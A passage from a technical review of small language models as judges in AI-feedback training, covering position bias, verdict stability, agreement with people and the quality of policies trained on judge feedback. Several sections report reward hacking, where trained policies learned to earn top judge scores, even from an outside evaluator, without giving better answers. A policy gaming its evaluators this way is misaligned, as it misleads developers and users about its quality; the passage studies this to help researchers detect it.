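Lee and colleagues also compared the three sizes of PaLM 2, released in 2023, on pairs of summaries. All three had the same prompt and reasoned before choosing. The agreement figures use verdicts averaged over both orders of the summaries.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Chose the same position after the swap | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
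| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

Extra-Small's choice between responses depended on their position more often than on their content. The direction of this bias also changed with model size, so a developer can't correct for it without measuring it first.

A simple model shows how averaging removes the bias. Let d be how strongly the judge favours response A for its content, and b how strongly it favours whichever response comes first. The probability that it picks A is then

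sigmoid(d + b) when A comes first, and sigmoid(d − b) when A comes second.

The average of the two probabilities is above 0.5 whenever d is above zero, so position no longer affects which response wins, but it still weakens the label. When d is 0.5 and there is no bias, the label for A is 0.62. If b is 3, the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.08, and the label falls to 0.52. A reward model that reproduced this label would learn a gap of 0.09 between the two scores instead of 0.50.

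Such a weak label can also easily flip, because the bias is probably not exactly the same in both orders. If b were 3 with A first and a little over 4 with B first, the average would favour B. If the judge writes only a letter, with no probabilities, two verdicts for the same position cancel out completely, so more than half of Extra-Small's pairs would give the reward model no training signal.

Instability would explain most of the 15-point gap between Extra-Small and Large if the averaged label were right half the time on pairs where the verdict followed position. By a rough calculation, Extra-Small would then have to be right on 79% of its other pairs to reach its overall score, compared with 80% for Small and 84% for Large. But if the averaged label were right on 60% of the position-driven pairs, Extra-Small's accuracy on the others would be only 66%, against 82% for Large, and lack of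 ability would matter much more.

Extra-Small's labels were still of some use. A reward model trained on them matched 66.4% of held-out human choices, compared with 74.2% for one trained on Large's labels. That gap of about 8 points is smaller than the 15-point gap between the judges themselves. This may be because a reward model isn't given a summary's position, so it can't learn the position bias directly.

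### Close calls and clear cases

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) measured stability and accuracy separately for two sizes of Google's Gemma-4, using 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. Crowdworkers had already rated each argument, and the difference between two arguments' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, shows how strongly people preferred one of them. Each model judged every pair in both orders. A pair counted as resolved only if the model chose the same argument both times, and the accuracy figures cover only resolved pairs.

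| | Gemma-4 4B | Gemma-4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on near-ties (difference of 0.25 or less) | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy on clear cases (difference above 0.75) | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy on all resolved pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Verdict changed with the order, near-ties | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Verdict changed with the order, clear cases | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| Unresolved pairs, including declared ties | 33.5% | 10.7% |

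Using a much larger model hardly improved accuracy on near-ties. The human scores are also least reliable on near-ties, since a different group of crowdworkers might well have ranked many of these pairs the other way. An accuracy of 55% on them is therefore weak evidence against a judge of any size.

On clear cases, the small judge was nearly as accurate as the large one when its verdict didn't depend on the order of the responses. But its verdict changed with the order on almost a quarter of clear cases. It was right in both orders on at most 72% of clear cases, compared with up to 93% for the large judge.

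If each unresolved pair counts as half right, overall accuracy is 69% for the 4B judge and 77% for the large one. Matching the large judge's accuracy on resolved pairs would raise the 4B judge's overall accuracy by only about 1 point. Matching its share of unresolved pairs would raise it by between 6 and 7 points, so the 4B judge's main weakness on this task was instability.

That calculation probably overstates the small judge's ability, because the pairs it resolved are likely to be easier than those it didn't. Instability and lack of ability are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. In the simple model above, a verdict flips whenever b is larger in magnitude than d, either because the judge strongly favours one position or because it barely detects the difference in content. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues attribute the small judge's flips on clear cases to limited capacity.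 Still, it chose the better argument in 93% of the clear cases it resolved, so it can judge arguments, at least when the difference is large.

The two judges also struggled with different qualities. The 4B judge left the most pairs unresolved when comparing the arguments' logic and the fewest when comparing their rhetoric, while the 31B judge did the opposite. Overall verdicts most often matched the verdict on rhetoric for the 4B judge and the verdict on logic for the 31B judge. A policy trained on the 4B judge's feedback might therefore learn to sound persuasive more than to reason well, although on the policy's own arguments, the 4B judge's overall verdicts matched its verdicts on rhetoric least often.

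### Position bias in larger models

Size is only a rough guide to position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including several leading models from early 2026. They showed each judge pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts favoring one position was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias, at 19 percentage points. On the same scale, PaLM 2 Extra-Small would have a bias of about 27 points and PaLM 2 Large about 8.

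Larger models weren't always less biased than smaller related ones. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8 points, while GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of 1 point. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no bias, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 12.5 points.

Position bias also depends on the task and prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4 points in this test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 samples. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of those samples, and the first in both orders for only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, picked the second response more than 60% of the time in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), although the order was random and people chose each position about equally often.

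Running a judge several times won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.992 out of 1, and also the strongest position bias.

Many judges were also less stable on harder pairs. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict when the two responses swapped order on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test of whether judges can find the correct answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, were more stable there than on MT-Bench. A developer can therefore measure, without human labels, how often swapping the order changes a judge's verdict on a sample of real training pairs. A high rate warns that the task is too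 hard for the judge, but a low rate doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

### Checking an answer is a different task

Some of the most encouraging results for small judges come from tests that give the judge the correct answer. These tests remove most of the disagreement between people, so a mismatch with human labels is more likely to be the judge's mistake. But checking an answer against a key is much easier than deciding which of two good responses people would prefer.

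*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen judges on 400 trivia questions, using eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules as the judges. Each judge, given the accepted answers, marked the responses of nine other models correct or incorrect. Human markers agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The paper used Scott's pi to measure agreement, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance.

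| Judge | Scott's pi with people |
|---|---|
| Human markers with their majority | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 |
| Rule: the answer contains an accepted answer | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 |

The small judges were clearly worse on a task that people found easy, so their errors can't be due to noisy human labels. But how a model was trained can matter as much as its size. A newer 8B Llama closed more than half of the gap between its predecessor and the 70B models, and Llama 2 70B did worse than Llama 2 13B.

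Most judges were lenient. Thakur and colleagues modelled each judge as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise tending to mark the answer correct. They estimated that Mistral 7B would accept about 26% of wrong answers, Llama 3.1 8B 19% and Llama 3 70B 12%. Partial answers were hard even for the strongest judges. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer.

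Order also affected these verdicts, even though each judge evaluated only one response at a time. All the small judges except Mistral 7B sometimes changed their verdicts when the accepted answers were listed in a different order, while the larger judges rarely did.

Mistral 7B still ranked the nine answering models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, and the text-matching rule reached 0.99. Like the Skywork reward model, a small judge can be good enough to compare finished models but too unreliable to reward single responses.

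Newer small models do much better at this kind of checking. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best judges from about 4B to 14B scored between 88% and 90%. Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 came first with 89.6%, and the 3.8B Phi-4-mini reached 88.2%. Qwen2.5 7B did worse, scoring 77.5% with a one-word verdict and 86.6% when it could reason first.

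These figures measure agreement with an answer key, not with people. Simple accuracy can also look high when most answers are right. The judges marked answers from two models, which solved 95% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A judge that marked every answer as correct would have scored about 89% on those problems.

Judges that were good at checking answers also weren't necessarily good at rating quality. When the same judges rated 80 MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4 fell from first to ninth, with a Spearman correlation of 0.21 with the reference scores. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. Because the sample is small, the uncertainty intervals are wide, at roughly 0 to 0.4 for Phi-4 and 0.4 to 0.7 for Phi-4-Reasoning. The reference scores came from two large language models, so even these results aren't direct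 evidence about human preferences.

### Why preference tests make judges look alike

Norman and colleagues tested the same judges on preference and correctness tasks. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B matched 81.0% of expert preferences and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9%, a gap of only 3.9 points. On JudgeBench, which measures correctness, they scored 64.5% and 96.4%. That 32-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain, even with only 350 items.

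Noise in human preferences can make a large difference in ability look small. Suppose the human choice identifies the better response on 88% of pairs, and the errors of people and judges are independent. A judge that is right with probability q then matches people on a share of pairs equal to

0.88 × q + 0.12 × (1 − q).

Suppose human choices are right 88% of the time and a judge's errors are independent of human errors. A judge that matches 81.0% of human choices would then be right 91% of the time, and one that matches 84.9% would be right 96% of the time. The lower-scoring judge would make more than twice as many errors. The 88% is only illustrative, but the example shows why a small judge that nearly equals a large one on a preference test may still be much worse.

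Large models didn't always do well on JudgeBench either. GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.4%, barely more than Qwen 3 8B. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in several of the newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't show how those models judge at their best.

On matters of taste, larger models may share a preference that people don't have. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories from reasoning models over stories from ordinary ones 55.2% of the time. The main AI judge preferred them 98.3% of the time, and all five judge setups, one of which used Llama 3.1 70B, favored them. Agreement with people averaged 64.9%. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, three language models agreed with one another on about 80% of pairs but with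 people on only about 70%, which also suggests shared tastes. Replacing a small judge with a bigger one, or with a panel of several, might not fix this kind of disagreement.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Having a small model reason before it judges may improve its verdicts with less compute than switching to a larger model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on *RewardBench* in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, presenting every pair in both orders. Each model judged once with its built-in thinking mode off and once with it on.

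| Judge | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | On | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Off | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | On | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | On | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The 0.6B model's results best support the claim that small models can't judge. It scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, with or without thinking. Most of these scores are close enough to 50% to be consistent with guessing. Its 44.5% on Chat Hard is lower than guessing would usually produce, and may mean that it tended to choose responses with certain features that were more common in the wrong answers. Yet the same model reached 83% on the ordinary chat pairs with thinking, so the difficulty of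 the pairs matters even for this model.

Thinking added about 10 points to the average score at every model size. The 1.7B model with thinking averaged 78%, almost as high as the 4B model without it (79%). Thinking took 2.5 to 4.3 times as much computation on the Reasoning subset, where it helped a great deal, and 1.3 to 1.9 times as much on every other subset. Putting seven worked examples in the 4B model's prompt took seven to nine times as much computation and added only 4.5 points.

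Thinking also made the 4B model's verdicts more stable. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the average share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 83% to 91%. The share rose most on Reasoning, from 76% to 96%, and did not improve on Chat, where it was already 95%. However, the 4B Gemma judge in the argument study also reasoned first and still changed its verdict with the order on about 30% of pairs.

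On Safety, a written rubric helped more than thinking did. It raised the 4B model's accuracy to 95.3% with about a quarter more computation, but it lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%, perhaps because that model couldn't follow the longer instructions. Similarly, in Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, more detailed guidelines helped only the strongest judges, and the others agreed less with people.

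Reasoning before a verdict doesn't always help a judge that has an answer key. Laddha and colleagues compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with verdicts after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. In mathematics, the short verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 judges that could do both, probably because the judge only had to compare two answers. On general reasoning, the verdicts after reasoning were more accurate for eight of the 13. Reasoning raised Qwen3 4B from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. It also raised the overall averages of the smallest models, including Qwen3 0.6B, which went from 67.9% to 76.4%.

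Most of this evidence comes from judges comparing responses or marking them correct or incorrect, so it may not apply to the ratings used in direct RLAIF. Even doubling the computation per rating would quickly add a lot to the total computation in direct RLAIF.

### Training a small judge

Training can make a judge more or less reliable without changing its size. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their 4B model on its own verdicts. For each moral dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. Verdicts that depended on the order counted as ties. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce the kinds of argument that won. The same model was both policy and judge, so training also changed the judge.

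On the human-written pairs the model resolved both before and after training, its accuracy hardly changed (82.4% to 82.2%). But the share of unresolved pairs rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because more verdicts depended on the order within the pair. Reporting accuracy only on resolved pairs would have hidden this increase.

The model's own answers to moral questions became more stable. Reversing the two options in ambiguous scenarios changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

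Training on outside labels can work much better. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 577,000 examples from public datasets, adding written critiques that argued for the right and wrong judgements. The paper reports that the model's accuracy on *RewardBench* rose from 75.0% to 89.1%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4o mini. Its average correlation with reference ratings on three other tests rose from 0.47 to 0.65. But on comparisons of long answers to questions, its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.8%.

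## What happens when a policy is trained on a judge's feedback

Results so far only loosely support the expectation that a judge that agrees with people more often will train a policy that people like better. Weak judges have sometimes trained good policies, and judges with almost identical agreement have trained very different ones. Testing this is expensive because each data point requires a full training run and a new round of human ratings.

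### How people rated Google's policies

Lee and colleagues had people rate the trained policies, so their results are still useful although the models date from 2023. Every policy started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For summarisation, they first fine-tuned this model on Reddit posts and human-written summaries. After reinforcement learning, three people ranked different policies' summaries of the same post, with no ties allowed.

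| Source of the reward | Reward model's accuracy on human choices | Preferred to the SFT baseline | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (RLHF) | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| Labels from PaLM 2 Large (RLAIF) | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small (RLAIF) | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| Ratings from PaLM 2 Extra-Small (direct RLAIF) | No reward model | 74% | 65% |

Between the first and third rows, the reward model's accuracy falls by 13 points but the policy's win rate falls by only 5. The win rates for the two sizes of labeller, 71% and 68%, were not significantly different statistically. When people compared the RLHF policy directly with the one trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels, they preferred each half the time. Training a reward model on human and AI labels together didn't help.

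Less accurate reward models didn't lead to clearly worse policies on the other two tasks either. In helpful dialogue, people preferred the RLHF policy to the baseline 64% of the time and the RLAIF policy 63% of the time, although the reward model trained on human labels was 8 points more accurate. On harmlessness, raters marked 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. But they judged only harmlessness, and a refusal easily passes that test, so the result doesn't show which policy was more useful.

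Both kinds of feedback led to longer summaries, and raters may simply like longer ones. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each pair of policies:

P(raters prefer A) = sigmoid(a + b × length of A / length of B).

Setting the two lengths equal gives the corrected win rate, sigmoid(a + b). For the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels, the correction lowered the win rate from 71% to 59%. This may overcorrect, because a longer summary can be better if it covers more of the post, and the correction removes that benefit too. Length mattered much less in helpful dialogue, where the correction lowered the RLAIF policy's win rate only from 63% to 61%.

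The corrected figures are also less stable than the raw ones. In a separate comparison, an RLHF policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, almost the same as in the table, but its corrected win rate was 67% instead of 61%. The last two rows of the table also differ by only 6 points, so the direct comparison is better evidence that rating summaries one at a time worked well. People preferred the direct RLAIF policy to the one trained on the same small model's labels 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction.

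In the experiment mentioned earlier, also by Lee and colleagues, a reward model with 77.9% accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 74.2%. In a direct comparison, people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. That policy also beat the baseline more often, 67% of the time versus 63%. It appears to follow the same recipe as the policy that scored 71% in the table, so scores can differ by 4 points without any change of method.

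Ranking the two policies by the accuracy of the labels themselves does give the right order, but a random ranking of two policies would be right half the time. It is safer to conclude that a 4-point lead in accuracy isn't a reliable reason to choose a reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) similarly found that larger reward models improved policies by up to 5% in mathematics but only marginally in other areas.

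### Why a weak labeller was good enough

Part of the explanation is that a reward model trains on tens of thousands of labels, and random errors tend to cancel out. The reward model trained on PaLM 2 Extra-Small's labels matched human choices slightly more often than the labels did. Direct RLAIF has no reward model, but the policy averages out errors in a similar way as it learns. If the policy wrote one summary of each post on every pass through the data, the judge gave more than 900,000 ratings.

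Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why the same small model did better when it rated responses directly, a result that averaging doesn't explain. Some of the judge's information may be lost when a reward model is trained to imitate the judge, and the reward model may become less accurate as the policy changes. Their experiment can't separate these two effects.

A third difference between these policies is how the small model judged summaries. To produce its labels, it compared two summaries at a time, and more than half of its verdicts followed their order. For direct RLAIF, it rated one summary at a time, which ruled out position bias. The gain may therefore come from avoiding this bias, with staleness contributing little or nothing. Training a reward model on the small model's ratings and using it to train a third policy would help settle this. If that policy matched direct RLAIF, whether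 the judge compares or rates summaries would matter more than staleness.

The starting policy was also easy to improve. It had learned to imitate human-written summaries from Reddit, and raters preferred the RLHF and RLAIF summaries to those about 80% of the time. A judge that can only recognise bad summaries is still useful for training a policy that writes many of them, but it would be much less useful if nearly all the summaries were decent, since small judges do little better than chance when two summaries are similar in quality.

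A weak baseline also makes the trained policies look more alike. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 74% and 68% against the baseline correspond to log-odds leads of 1.05 and 0.75, so the better policy should beat the other 57% of the time. It actually won 60% of the time, so the 6-point gap in the table corresponds to a gap of about 20 points (60% to 40%) when people compare the two directly. Future studies should compare trained policies directly when possible.

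Length probably accounts for some of the small labeller's success as well. After the correction for length, the policies trained on labels from the largest and smallest models both beat the baseline 59% of the time, so longer responses may be most of what the policy gained from the small model's labels over the large model's. But 59% is still better than even, so on this evidence length can't explain all of the improvement over the baseline. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

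From each training run, Lee and colleagues took four saved versions of the policy that earned high rewards. To choose one, they had a language model compare each version's responses with the baseline's, and they read about a dozen examples themselves. They would probably have rejected a version that had begun to exploit its reward model, so raters mostly saw policies from before any serious decline.

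The policies still had small faults. They often added stray full stops or spaces to the ends of summaries, which the researchers removed before anyone rated them. Several RLAIF summaries also ended with "How do I get over this?" although the original posts had not asked that. The RLHF policy made mistakes too. For example, it invented the author's age in one summary. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

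### Learning from the judge's answers instead

A strong judge could also help a policy by writing good answers for it to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argued that many reported gains from AI feedback arose because the policy had not first been trained on the judge's own answers. Developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with feedback from the stronger GPT-4, so some of the improvement may only have made up for the weaker model's answers.

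To test this, they fine-tuned several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In the AI feedback version, a model first imitated a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, a judge compared the model's own answer with the teacher's, and the model learned from these verdicts through DPO. In the simpler version, the model just imitated the teacher's answers to all the prompts. Each model then answered 805 test instructions, and an AI evaluator compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

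With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge, feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most base models. But simply imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, adding feedback brought little or no improvement. Claude gave similar results. The standard error on each win rate is about 1.7 points, so feedback could still have added a few points in these cases.

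These results are more striking because the test favoured AI feedback. GPT-4 supplied the training verdicts and judged the final answers with the same prompt, so a policy trained on its feedback should have had an advantage. The experiment is also limited because no people rated the answers. A policy could produce answers that GPT-4 prefers but users don't, or the reverse.

Sharma and colleagues also exchanged the preference data of two base models.

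| Base model | Trained on pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Trained on pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved the win rate by less than 3 points, while changing the base model moved it by more than 23. Even if the same judge agreed with people equally well for two teams, they could report very different benefits just because they started from different base models.

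A toy example in the same paper shows how even a perfect judge can produce a mediocre policy. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by their true quality. A teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates the teacher. The other writes pairs of its own answers, receives a correct verdict on each pair, and learns a reward from the verdicts. Its new probability for each answer is proportional to

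old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how strongly the policy stays close to where it started. With the β of 0.1 used here, an answer that the student gives a thousand times less often than another needs a reward 0.69 higher just to become equally common. The student hardly ever gives the best answers, so it has few chances to learn about them, and the copy that imitates the teacher ends up better. In the main experiments each pair already included a teacher's answer, so this mechanism can't fully account for those results.

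The objection applies well to the policy that Lee and colleagues trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels. The baseline had learned from Reddit summaries, the labeller was a much larger model, and nobody tested a policy that imitated the larger model's own summaries. Such a policy might have done just as well.

A stronger model's knowledge can't explain the gain from direct RLAIF in helpful dialogue. The judge was exactly the same model as the starting policy, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. The model must have been able to recognise better answers than it usually wrote, or at least answers that people preferred.

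### Similar agreement, different policies

More recently, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested directly whether a judge's agreement predicts what happens when it is used to train a policy. In place of human raters, they used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, to score answers from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the small judges wrote a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies with the small judges and used the large model to score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

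Using the large model as the standard for both the judges and the policies removes a common difficulty. If a judge agrees with the large model but trains a policy that the large model rates poorly, noisy human labels can't be the reason.

Before training, the small judges agreed with the reference much less. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for the prompted 14B model without reasoning, and 0.61 when the reference had written a separate rubric for each prompt. Training raised agreement to between 0.86 and 0.90 for most judges, but the policies trained on those judges' feedback turned out very differently.

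| Judge after training | Agreement with the reference (alpha) | Policy's result according to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, also imitated the reference's reasoning | 0.859 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, also imitated the reference's reasoning | 0.893 | High scores |

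Reward hacking here means that the policy's scores from its own judge approached the maximum while its scores from the reference fell. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, but the judge with the lowest agreement did not. Larger judges without reasoning let the reference scores peak higher and delayed their decline, but none prevented it.

The two groups differed in whether the judge had learned to imitate the reference's reasoning as well as its scores. The amount of reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse reward hacking than one that averaged 200, and neither did as well overall as the version that averaged 982. Agreement also rose with the length of the reasoning (0.80, 0.86 and 0.89), so among these three judges, higher agreement did correspond to better training results.

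These numbers may overstate how much better the judges that imitated the reference's reasoning are as trainers. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the best-scoring Llama 3.1 8B policy and found it had consistently learned to win high scores without giving better answers. The reference model gave these answers high marks, and several attempts to rewrite its instructions didn't fix the problem.

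The same policy also got undeservedly high scores from GPT-4.1, a stronger judge from a different model family that was not used in its training. On the creative writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 rated the policy's answers above those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed the small policy above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. A developer who used GPT-4.1 to check the policy would have wrongly concluded that training had gone extremely well.

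So the judges that agreed with the reference in both scores and reasoning may only have led the policy to errors that the reference shared. Shared errors are harder to detect because all the scores rise, and somebody has to read the answers to notice. The failure of a judge without reasoning shows up as a drop in the reference's scores.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with an ordinary Qwen3 4B that reasoned before judging but had not been trained as a judge. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to testing direct RLAIF with a small zero-shot judge. The scores the judge gave rose quickly, but the policies improved only to a limited extent by the reference's measure. Training with Google's small judge had produced much better results in human evaluations, perhaps because the policy started from a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues' policies were already capable chat models, which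 left less room for easy gains. The two experiments also differ in their evaluators, training methods and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Comparing answers instead of scoring them did not solve the problem. In a smaller test, 8B judges trained to compare pairs had an accuracy against the reference of 90.0% without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Training a policy with the non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge got high scores, again by exploiting the evaluators. Training also took about six times as long because the judge had to compare each answer with the others written for the same prompt.

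### How training finds errors that tests miss

The number of answers involved helps explain the gap between agreement and training results. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a feature that gets the judge's top score but makes the answer useless. Liu and colleagues tested agreement on 738 examples, which would have about a 7% chance of including at least one such answer. Their policies wrote at least 1,000 answers at each of up to 1,200 training steps. At the starting rate, the feature would appear more than 100 times, and each reward for it would make it more common.

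If a judge's mistakes were mild and random, stronger training would still improve the policy, only more slowly. Performance falls when the judge scores some answers far too highly and the policy can learn to produce them. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is a risk for both trained reward models and prompted judges. A prompted judge can't become outdated in the way a reward model does, but it stays the same throughout training, so the policy has many chances to learn to exploit its weaknesses.

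Some training methods also magnify very small preferences. Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt (eight in this case) and each answer's learning signal is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If seven answers score 7.00 and the eighth scores 7.01, the eighth gets a signal of about 2.6. It would get the same signal if it had scored 9.00, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the lead. When the answers are otherwise tied, a judge that favours a certain tone by a hundredth of a point can therefore push the policy towards that tone as strongly as a large difference in quality would.

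Lee and colleagues used a simpler method, which subtracts a predicted reward from the actual one without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small. This might have made their policies less sensitive to slight biases in the judge, but none of these studies tested both methods on the same judge.

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of this penalty with their 14B judge without reasoning, and reward hacking appeared at every strength. Lee and colleagues also used a penalty and reported no such problem, but they selected their final policies partly by reading the outputs. Stopping early and reading samples may help more than the penalty.

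Noise in the labels also affects the results of training. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues built a simulator that replaces human raters with language models, so that training methods can be tested cheaply. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, but training on its feedback gave different results from training on human feedback, especially for over-optimisation. The team then used 13 simulated raters with different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random. With this noisier feedback, policies over-optimised their reward models much as they did with human labels. A consistent AI judge may therefore be a poor guide to how training on human labels would go, even if it often agrees with people.

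The simulator ranked training methods almost exactly as people did. The Spearman correlation was 0.98 across methods and existing models, and 0.94 across only the methods that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves. This is good evidence that AI feedback can help a researcher choose between methods such as PPO and best-of-N sampling. It is weaker evidence that people like the policies that AI feedback produces, because in the main comparison simulated raters scored the policies trained on simulated feedback, while people scored the ones trained on human feedback.

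### Eighty-nine pairs and a very small policy

The newest and smallest experiment, reported in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026), aimed to make a Chinese model with 0.6 billion parameters sound less like a machine. The model wrote eight short essays for each of 32 prompts. The language model GLM-5.3-Flash compared pairs of essays on the same prompt twice, once in each order, and Qian kept the 307 of 382 pairs where both verdicts agreed. In the first run, Qian trained the policy on 89 of these pairs with DPO, which took four and a half minutes.

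On eight prompts held out from training, the new policy won 18 of 24 comparisons with the original, lost 2 and tied 4. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 0.833, with a 95% interval from 0.708 to 0.938. GLM-5.3-Flash judged these comparisons as well as providing the training feedback, and no people took part. The result shows that the policy learned to write essays this judge rates higher, even on new prompts, but not that readers would prefer them.

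The interval is probably too narrow as well. It is close to the interval you get if you treat the 24 comparisons as independent, but there were three for each prompt. If results on the same prompt correlate at 0.5, the 24 comparisons carry as much information as about 12 independent ones, and the lower limit drops to roughly 0.66. The judge would still clearly prefer the policy.

One improvement doesn't depend on the judge's taste. The original model often got stuck repeating itself, and a simple measure of repetition fell from 0.114 to zero, a change most readers would surely welcome. The improvement also fits Lee and colleagues' results, where a starting policy with obvious faults gained a lot from rough feedback.

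When Qian used 240 pairs instead of 89, the essays shrank to a median of 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. The policy had learned from the judge, which preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the training pairs. Restricting the data to pairs of nearly equal length didn't fix this, perhaps because a more conversational style tends to be shorter. Google's summaries had grown longer under AI feedback, so developers can't assume that length bias will always make outputs shorter or always make them longer.

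Qian's remedy was to add a second goal to the training, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to the preferred essays themselves:

loss = DPO loss − w × (average log probability per token of the preferred essay).

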